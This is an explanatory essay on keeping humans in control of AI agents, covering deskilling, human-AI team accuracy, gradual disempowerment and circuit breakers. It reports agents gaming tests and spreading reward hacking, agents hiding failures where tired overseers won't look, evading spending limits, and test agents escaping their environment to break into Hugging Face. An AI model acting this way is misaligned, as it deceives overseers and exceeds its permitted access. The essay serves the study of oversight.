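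Taking over is even harder. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn which strategies work by trying them and seeing the results. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Operators don't have that time in an emergency, and they need more skill than on a normal day because something unusual has gone wrong.

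The problem grows when new people take over the job. The first supervisors of an automated plant learned by running it by hand, but their successors never had that chance. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

At the supplier company, the clerk who used to process invoices by hand knows which suppliers often change their details and which never do. After three years of watching a reliable agent, the clerk may have forgotten much of this. A clerk who joined after the agent arrived may never have known it. *Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier research and industrial experience, and it can't show how quickly such knowledge fades in office work.

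### Evidence that skills fade or never form

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during bowel examinations. Doctors then used the AI in only some examinations, and the researchers compared their unaided examinations before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

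Three months is a very short time for experts to lose a skill, which is one reason to be cautious. The study was also observational, so something other than the AI may have changed. For example, the number of colonoscopies in the data rose sharply over the same period, and busier doctors may find fewer growths. Or the doctors may still have recognised adenomas as well as ever but searched less carefully without the AI's highlights. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would be just as harmful to a patient whose doctor had to work without the AI.

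Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, avoided the problem of changing conditions by running a randomised trial. They gave 52 mostly junior programmers tasks that required an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a later quiz taken without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults), which is much of the work when a coding agent goes wrong. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

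Participants who handed the coding to the assistant tended to score badly, while those who asked it for explanations or put conceptual questions to it did much better. But participants chose how to use it, so the better learners may simply have been more curious.

The trial lasted one session and used a chat assistant instead of an agent. It concerns people failing to develop skills rather than losing them, so it supports Bainbridge's worry about the next generation more than the worry about today's experts. Companies that hire fewer junior engineers add to the first worry because, as Hochstein notes, senior engineers have to start as junior ones.

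### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues draw on findings like these to argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who delegates to an agent has fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations or solve problems unaided, so experts get out of practice and newcomers may never become experts.

The paper then describes how training could make this worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and they judge deployed agents partly by how users behave. An alert overseer may not approve a doubtful plan, but a tired one approves anything that reads fluently. If the developer counts approvals from both as successes, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such summaries make the next overseer less careful, and the cycle repeats without anyone intending it.

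Suppose the payment agent can put a new bank account either at the top of its request or in the last line. If tired clerks approve 80% of requests with the account at the top and 98% of those with it in the last line, an agent trained to win approvals will learn to put it in the last line. Mitchell and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They add that an agent that can predict what people won't inspect could keep its failures there.

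Some parts of this argument are much better supported than others. Experiments and accident investigations have shown that people who supervise automation pay less attention to it and lose track of what it is doing. Early evidence suggests that using AI can weaken skills or prevent people from learning them. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity, but a brain measurement during essay writing is weak evidence about the ability to supervise an agent.

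It is much less clear that overseeing agents, rather than using AI to do a task, causes lasting harm. The Polish doctors were using AI as an aid, not supervising an agent. The paper's focus on users who are also overseers makes sense, because many people now do both, but it makes the effects of using AI hard to separate from the effects of overseeing it. The paper also groups approval fatigue, which a night's sleep may cure, with skill loss, which may take months of practice to reverse.

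The training loop is a conjecture, and the paper labels its diagram of it "potential". Some parts of the loop have been observed. People prefer and trust models that agree with them, and researchers have caught agents hiding failures by making up files or reporting unsupported results. But the paper presents no case in which training on careless approvals made a deployed agent harder to oversee. Developers could also weaken any such loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the approved action was right.

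Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete, and that designers who treat today's findings as permanent will solve the wrong problem. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often as part of a plan that is still changing. They point to the growing number of users who report trouble staying attentive. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust, and that better reasoning can make some failures more common, such as inventing tools or misreporting what a tool returned.

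The comparison with search engines is a fair reason to expect that overseeing agents will be harder, but people can learn to do hard things. Self-reports are weak evidence either way, since people who are coping well have less reason to write about it. The strongest argument in the reply is the speed of change, because a person who has learned one agent's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next model.

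People may also adapt in ways that make them worse at oversight. If an agent makes one wrong payment in 10,000 and the company makes 300 payments a day, the clerk will see about one error a month. Paying less attention is a natural response, and it is how complacency develops. A better test of the objection would follow the same overseers for many months, plant occasional errors in the agents' work and compare their results with those of colleagues who still do the work by hand.

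## Will people be removed from agent-run systems altogether?

Companies are already removing people from individual actions, and they will probably keep doing so wherever errors do little harm or are easy to count. People are much less certain to disappear from whole processes or to lose authority over the systems that run them.

These would be very different changes for the supplier company. People are removed from a single action when nobody can approve or stop the €18,000 payment. They are removed from the whole process when agents also write the payment rules, investigate exceptions and audit the accounts, so that no employee deals with supplier payments. They lose authority when nobody can change the agents' goals or shut the agents down, perhaps because the company could not operate for a week without them. An owner could have full authority over how the company makes payments without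 ever seeing one, and a clerk could still be approving each payment after people have lost control of the company.

The case for complete removal begins with the claim that people eventually make a good system worse.

### How human-computer teams lost their edge in chess

A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. The next year Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player uses a computer. These human-computer teams, known as centaurs, did well for about a decade. The economist Tyler Cowen writes in *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that in 2008 the best teams were still stronger than the programs alone in 90-minute games.

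In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, compares 850 team performances from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by programs playing alone. Teams take 85 of the top 100 places when he ranks performances by how often the moves match those of a later, stronger program, but slightly under half when he ranks them by the size of the errors.

The programs of that time already played better than any person, but people could still help because they knew how the programs differed and where they were weak. Cowen explains that a person could notice where two programs' analyses differed and have both search deeper, or remember that one of them misjudged blocked pawns. People can therefore remain useful for years after a machine has overtaken them.

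People became less useful as the programs lost their recognisable flaws, and this happened first in fast games. By 2013, some commentators thought that people added nothing at 90 minutes a game but still helped when players had a day for each move. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best centaur came third.

People could improve on computers' play for a little longer in slow games. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players may use computers and think for days. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards describes an earlier win in which the programs recommended a line that gained a pawn but led to a drawn ending. He found a rook move whose strength was beyond what they could calculate. Newer programs have eliminated most of those weaknesses. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence*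 (2022) reports that Edwards won the championship with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Only one of the championship's other 120 games was won without such an error or forfeit.

All those draws suggest that people had almost nothing left to add, not that they made the play worse, though they may do that too in very fast games. Software has even taken over choosing which program to trust. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), Cowen points to a system that combines up to ten chess programs and switches between them when one gets stuck. It played better than AlphaZero, the program its makers started from.

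Chess is unusually well suited to removing people, because both players agree on the goal and everything that matters is on the board. Matching an invoice to a purchase order is quite similar, but finding out whether the packaging supplier really changed banks requires information that isn't in the company's files.

### When human review lowers accuracy

Experiments on other tasks show a pattern like the one in chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, which, apart from a correction for small samples, is

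g = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

A *g* of −0.5 means that the combination scored half a standard deviation, or half the typical spread of scores, lower than whatever it is being compared with. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (−0.23). The combination beat both partners when the person was the stronger one (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

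Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference. The AI was equally accurate in both, and the participants came from the same pool and used the same interface.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as the clerk does at an approval gate.

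These results come from the AI of the early 2020s. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments predate the leading language models and mostly used classifiers, programs that sort things into fixed categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. Still, the two analyses found a loss in almost entirely different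 studies, so it is hard to dismiss as an artefact of old technology.

Medical trials show how much results depend on the way clinicians and AI work together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems. In the collaborative groups, the clinician and the AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then set out where they agreed and differed. These clinicians averaged 82% or 85%, depending on whose opinion came first, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the teams could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which simply giving doctors a model helped much less. Doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided doctors.

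The trial used written cases, which favour the model because somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. Reviews of the medical evidence also reach different conclusions. *From de-skilling to up-skilling* cites one in which doctors working with AI outperform both doctors alone and AI alone.

Some simple arithmetic explains how review can hurt. Let *e* be the share of actions that an agent gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks. Review raises accuracy only if

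e × c > (1 − e) × f

In Yan's study of plain-language permission requests, people blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions and 5.9% of necessary ones. At those rates, review prevents more errors than it causes only if more than about 9% of the agent's actions are wrong. If an agent makes one error in 10,000 payments and a clerk catches half of the errors, the clerk must wrongly refuse fewer than one good payment in 20,000 for review to improve accuracy.

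But accuracy is a poor guide when one kind of error costs far more than the other. Suppose one payment in 10,000 sends €18,000 to a fraudster. A clerk who catches half of these frauds saves €9,000 per 10,000 payments. Checking each payment for a minute takes 167 hours, which costs €5,000 at €30 an hour. If the clerk also questions 100 good payments, at €10 each to sort out, the total cost is €6,000. The company is €3,000 better off, even though the process now makes about 100 mistakes instead of one.

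If the agent's error rate then halves, the clerk saves only €4,500, which is less than the clerk's time costs. Better agents strengthen the case for removing people, but when that case becomes strong enough depends on the cost of a missed error. It may already be strong enough for a payment of €18, but could take a very long time to become so for one of €18 million.

### Losing to those who let go

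A cautious company might keep the clerk even at a loss, but competition may prevent it from doing so for long. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI.

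Expectations and the number of agents both add to the pressure to remove people. If a company thinks that agents will do its accounts in five years, it has little reason to train accountants now, so it will have fewer people who could oversee the agents by then. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and reports that a human in the loop isn't always the recommended safeguard.

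The argument applies more strongly to armies, because a delay can decide a fight. If a missile will arrive in ten seconds and an officer needs fifteen to approve a response, an army that requires approval can't respond in time. A state that bans automatic responses may fear losing a war to a state that allows them. One practitioner whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed expected this kind of pressure to change the law quickly in an active conflict.

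In business, the argument is weaker when a company bears the losses from its own mistakes. The supplier company loses €18,000 when it misses a fraud, so it has a reason to keep any check that pays for itself, and a rival that drops the check will be worse off. The danger is greater when somebody else bears the loss. If an agent leaks the suppliers' bank details, most of the harm falls on the suppliers, and a careless company could undercut a careful one for years.

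### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use competition as one part of a larger argument about authority. It concerns whole societies instead of single workplaces, and it doesn't require any AI system to seize power. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also respond to people because they need human labour and thought.
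3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economies, cultures and states affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape the law, for example.
6. Therefore people could gradually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and the loss could be permanent.

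The argument also assumes that institutions respond to people partly because they need them. States have relied on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. According to research cited by Kulveit and colleagues, this reliance pushed governments to fund schools and extend political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. On a smaller scale, the supplier company listens to its clerks partly because they could stop the payments by striking, and they lose that leverage once agents make the payments.

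The argument also implies that making each agent obedient would not be enough. Every company's agents might do exactly what the company wants while people in general lose their jobs, their spending power and finally their political influence. In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer steer the economy. In the severe version, AI outbids them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

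History offers some evidence that being needed helped people gain rights, but much less about whether they would lose those rights if nobody needed them. Retired people supply little labour and no soldiers, yet they vote in large numbers and governments court them. A defender of the argument could reply that retired people live among workers whom the state still needs. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen these systems operate without depending on people, which makes the premise hard to test. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes on workers may be the closest comparison.

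*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a weakness, because people losing jobs and influence can still vote, strike and sue in the early stages, when institutions need them most. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to win over governments and the public before that resistance succeeds. They may be right, but their conclusion then depends on a political contest whose result nobody knows. The argument is a believable account of how people could lose authority without a takeover, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that they will.

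### Why people might stay

An agent can't pay a fine, lose its job or go to prison, so courts, insurers and customers want a person or company to be accountable for what it does. Some laws already require human oversight. This is a good reason to expect people to keep authority over agents, but little reason for them to approve each action. Company directors are accountable for thousands of decisions they never see, and Amazon's employees are accountable in the same way for the agents they deploy.

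Somebody also has to decide what the agents are for. If the supplier company is short of cash, it may have to choose between paying a small supplier that could go bankrupt and a large one that charges interest. It may also have to decide whether to accept one more fraud a year in order to pay everyone two days sooner. An agent can estimate the consequences of each choice, perhaps better than the owner can, but no test can show which choice is correct, because that depends on what the owner wants and owes to other people. The experiments on accuracy can't settle such questions, because the researchers chose the measure of success beforehand.

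Mitchell and colleagues argue that a perfect agent is not a realistic goal, because different users can want conflicting things. They are responding to the view, which some people hold, that alignment research will make oversight obsolete as agents learn what people want. They add that feedback is becoming a less reliable way to correct agents, because developers increasingly get it from other models instead of humans. An owner may still let agents set the priorities. The owner then takes no part in a great many decisions, but keeps authority as long as it is practical to withdraw that permission.

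A more technical reason to want a person somewhere in the process is that an automated reviewer may share the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of payments wrong and its reviewer misses a tenth of those errors, leaving 0.1% of payments wrong. If the reviewer instead misses half of the errors because it shares the agent's blind spots, and a tenth of the rest, the figure rises to 0.55%. Choosing a reviewer from another developer may not solve this. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues had a Claude model audit the work of OpenAI's models, and they warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make them worse reviewers.

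People are not automatically independent either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that human and machine judgements can be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or assumptions. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved nearly all of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed. A check is independent when its information comes from a different source. A clerk who phones the packaging supplier, using a number from an old contract, learns something that neither model could get from the invoice. An agent could make the same call, so the example supports using an outside source more than it supports using a person. People have a clearer advantage when the company's own records are wrong and they know better, for instance from years of dealing with the supplier.

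Agents also still fall short on real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard expected of people. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the standard in either round. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about three weeks. It would be unwise to rely on this shortfall for long as a reason to keep people involved.

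For now, agents still have weaknesses, but these are getting harder to find. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the newest Claude model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that the gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. A reviewer who can't say where an agent is weak has to check everything or guess where to look.

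### Where the two sides disagree

Whether people keep reviewing individual actions depends mostly on whether their review improves accuracy. The published evidence leans toward removing them, but most of the research doesn't address the question. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a test of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether the person improved accuracy or reduced it.

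The experiments also usually have both partners do the whole task. Only three in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts. Their average result was positive (0.22), but with so few experiments it could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results, though they may have differed in other ways too. Supporters of retention would predict this, since a clerk who phones suppliers contributes more than one who rereads invoices. A better test would send the same real payments, with some planted frauds, through the agent alone, through the agent and an automated reviewer, and through both with a clerk added. It would run for months and count the losses in euros.

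The future of whole processes, and of authority over them, depends more on whether competition overrides rules, and the evidence on that is thin and mixed. Programmers quickly dropped approvals where no rule stopped them, and Anthropic and OpenAI introduced automated review within a few weeks of each other. Yet a bank in Bosch and colleagues' interviews still requires a person for every AI system, and Amazon added human reviews after a run of failures on its website, although both companies face competition. These cases cover a short period when keeping people was still fairly cheap, so they can't show what happens when it becomes expensive. Chess organisers have kept human championships going despite far stronger machines, but that is a poor guide to work such as accounting, which has no audience that wants to watch people do it.

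The competitive argument would gain support if companies under strict oversight rules lost business to companies under looser ones, and governments then relaxed the strict rules. It would be weaker if companies that ran agents without human supervision had to pay insurers and customers enough to cancel out their savings. The outcome could differ by industry, depending on who pays for the agents' errors.

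Even if the rules survive, the role they protect may have no effect. Mitchell and colleagues want people to stay, but they fear that overseers will end up certifying actions whose consequences they can't anticipate. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* likewise warns against keeping a person "ceremonially" in the loop. The clerk who approves 300 payments with one button already has a nearly ceremonial role. Legal authority to say no is not enough, since Anthropic's testers had full power to refuse dangerous commands and rarely did.

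Having to sign for an agent's payments gives a person a reason to demand spending limits and good records before agreeing to sign. Those safeguards can prevent losses even if the signer never refuses a payment, so a role that looks like a formality could still be useful. Tests of single approvals would miss this effect. To detect it, researchers would have to compare losses at similar companies with and without a named signer.

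The direct effect is easier to measure. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, and tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. The supplier company could start by putting one false bank account in each month's invoices, with the transfer blocked, and recording whether the clerk asks about it.

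## Can people be kept as circuit breakers?

People are well suited to deciding when a halted system may restart. They are much less reliable at halting it, because harm can spread before anyone notices, so an automatic trigger usually has to stop it.

One proposal for keeping people involved lets agents run freely but gives people the power to halt them and decide when they resume. A circuit breaker halts a process when a set condition is met and keeps it halted until it is allowed to resume. The supplier company's agent would pay invoices with nobody approving or watching until something tripped the breaker. Someone would then find out what had happened and decide what to do. US stock markets have had circuit breakers since 1988, so there is a long record to learn from.

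### The four parts of a circuit breaker

A household circuit breaker trips when the current passes a limit. It cuts power to one circuit and stays off until somebody switches it back on. Any circuit breaker needs the same four parts: a condition that trips it, a defined set of things it stops, a safe state to leave them in, and someone or something that may reset it.

For the supplier company, the breaker might trip after more than three payments to new bank accounts within an hour. It would stop outgoing payments but let the agent keep reading and matching invoices. In the safe state, every payment would be either sent and entered in the accounts or not sent at all. Only the finance manager could reset the breaker, after the clerk had phoned the suppliers.

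People can also trip a breaker by hand, but this only works if somebody recognises the danger and acts on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, describes an escalator accident in Massachusetts in February 2026. Riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use, and he later died. An agent's mistake is usually harder to recognise than the danger of an escalator, and the clerk may not feel entitled to stop the whole company's payments on a hunch.

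The reset suits people better because the process has already stopped, which gives them time to look for the cause. But a designer can easily leave them out of this step too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause that saves the agent's state and waits for a condition to be met, with an optional time limit. If the condition is the finance manager's approval and there is no time limit, the manager is in the loop for the restart. With a two-hour limit, the agent resumes when the time runs out, even if the manager never saw the alarm.

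### What stock markets have learned

*Stock market circuit breakers*, an official US guide for investors, sets out the rules for halting trading. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops across the market for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds.

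These breakers trip automatically, and after the shorter halts trading resumes on a timer. During a halt, people check the news and reconsider their orders. The markets are therefore good evidence about automatic trips and pauses, but weaker evidence about how well a person judges when to resume.

The market-wide breaker tripped only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, and then four times in ten days as the pandemic began, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, found no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it neared those four halts, and suggests it would probably have been fine without them. Prices can fall because of panic or because investors respond sensibly to bad news, and a trigger based only on price fires in both cases.

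A much shorter pause seems to have helped in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and rebounded within about half an hour. One seller's program was selling futures contracts on the S&P 500 as the crash unfolded. *The Flash Crash*, a journal article that quotes the regulators' findings, reports that by 2:45 p.m. buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in those futures for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

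CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked well. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* in the trade publication FOW. Nobody can diagnose a market in five seconds, so the pause probably worked because the immediate problem was a temporary shortage of buyers, which could correct itself.

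The pause also covered only one market. The seller's program kept selling until 2:51, and a second shortage of buyers began in individual shares at about the time of the pause, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had no automatic halt when its software failed on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers, and old code on the eighth kept sending orders that the market had already filled. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. It ultimately lost more than $460 million.

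People had several chances to step in. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not review them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The monitoring tool raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

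That account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not halt anything. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a breaker set at a hundred times the account's limit would have tripped in under a minute and a half. If losses had grown in step with the positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million instead of $460 million.

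A badly set circuit breaker can make matters worse, as happened in China in January 2016. A 5% move in an index of large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. According to the timeline in Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, the first halt on 4 January began at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed for the day at 1:33, which left only about six minutes of trading in between. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator withdrew the breaker the same day. The regulator said the breaker had done more harm than good, though it was not the main reason for the slump, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

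An approaching halt can speed up selling, which economists call the magnet effect. Investors who expect the market to close rush to sell while they can, and their selling brings the closure nearer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect from a model of investors' behaviour and finds the predicted rise in volatility in US data as the trigger approaches. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) analyses more than 30 million trading records from China's four halts. Prices tended to fall further as a limit approached, and the effect was stronger for the limit that would close the market for the day. The study adjusted for the tendency of falling prices to keep falling, but researchers still disagree about whether the effect occurred in China.

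People who depend on an agent may act like investors who rush to sell before trading halts. If the supplier company's breaker caps each day's payments at €200,000 and the total has reached €190,000 by noon, staff may hurry their own invoices through before the agent stops. The Chinese case also shows the risk of resetting a breaker on a timer. When the 15 minutes had passed, the reasons for selling remained, and the market soon hit the next limit.

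### A breaker for coding agents

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that companies could shut agents down automatically in much the same way, for instance after an influx of jobs from unknown accounts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a graded version for large groups of agents that trade with one another. A sudden jump in transactions might at first only slow the most active agents, while a severe disturbance would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

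Claude Code has a simple circuit breaker. It returns to manual approval after its automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. After each block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. If the agent reaches either limit and there is no user to ask, the program ends the process. The breaker trips automatically and applies to one session, but it does not undo the agent's earlier actions.

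A circuit breaker that called in a person at the first block would interrupt people too often. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured in early tests, about a third of harmless sessions with 100 actions would contain at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. In real use, Anthropic reports, about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block of some kind. If the agent can try again after a block, most false alarms cause little disruption.

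Waiting for three blocks also has a drawback, because the reviewer must catch three bad actions in a row. It misses 17% of real cases of overstepping, so it would stop all three only 57% of the time if its errors were independent. In the other 43% of cases, at least one bad action would get through before the breaker trips. Near-identical attempts would tend to get the same verdict, which would bring the 43% closer to 17%.

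The person who takes over may not do much better, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. Three blocks in a row may make a user more careful, but the experiment did not test that.

### How many alarms would be false?

Serious harm is rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, 10 of them harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

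| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless tasks | About 100 | About 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of the 109 or so alarms are real, or about one in twelve. In general,

share of alarms that are real = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

where *h* is the share of tasks that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful tasks that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless tasks that it wrongly flags. Catching all ten harmful tasks would raise the share of real alarms only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, with about 10 false alarms and 9 real ones.

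The burden of false alarms depends on how much each one stops. If an alarm halts only the task that caused it, and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking the 109 alarms takes about nine hours of work a day. If every alarm halts all the agents, the company stops about once every 13 minutes, day and night. A company-wide breaker therefore needs a trigger that fires much less often, such as several similar alarms within an hour, which means the company has to accept some harm before the breaker trips.

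Frequent false alarms also teach people to restart tasks without checking them. In this example, someone who immediately restarts every halted task is right about eleven times out of twelve, but also restarts all nine harmful tasks that the detector caught.

### Why halting one agent may not be enough

A circuit breaker stops everything on its circuit, but agents that share files and messages can carry on a bad practice after the agent that started it has stopped. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads between agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it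 made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw cheating that the check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 34% of those agents cheated too. One likely reason is that the rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test.

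Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

None of these experiments halted an agent, so they test a circuit breaker only indirectly. But they suggest that halting the first agent to cheat may achieve little once other agents have read its work. Suppose one of the supplier company's agents finds that splitting a large invoice in two avoids a spending limit, and records the trick in a file that all the company's agents use. Stopping only that agent would leave the file in place, so the company would also have to block access to the file and check the agents that had already read it.

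The results also suggest that, at the reset, starting a fresh agent is safer than resuming the old one. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

Correcting the shared record helps only partly. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no verdict attached, compared with 82% for a cheat marked as accepted. No one has tested whether deleting the cheat from the record would stop the spread.

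These rates will vary with the model and the task. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Cheating was also the only way to pass, which is not true of most work.

When agents cross from one company's systems into another's, no single company can stop everything. Perez describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but it didn't know where the agents came from, so it could not have switched them off. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

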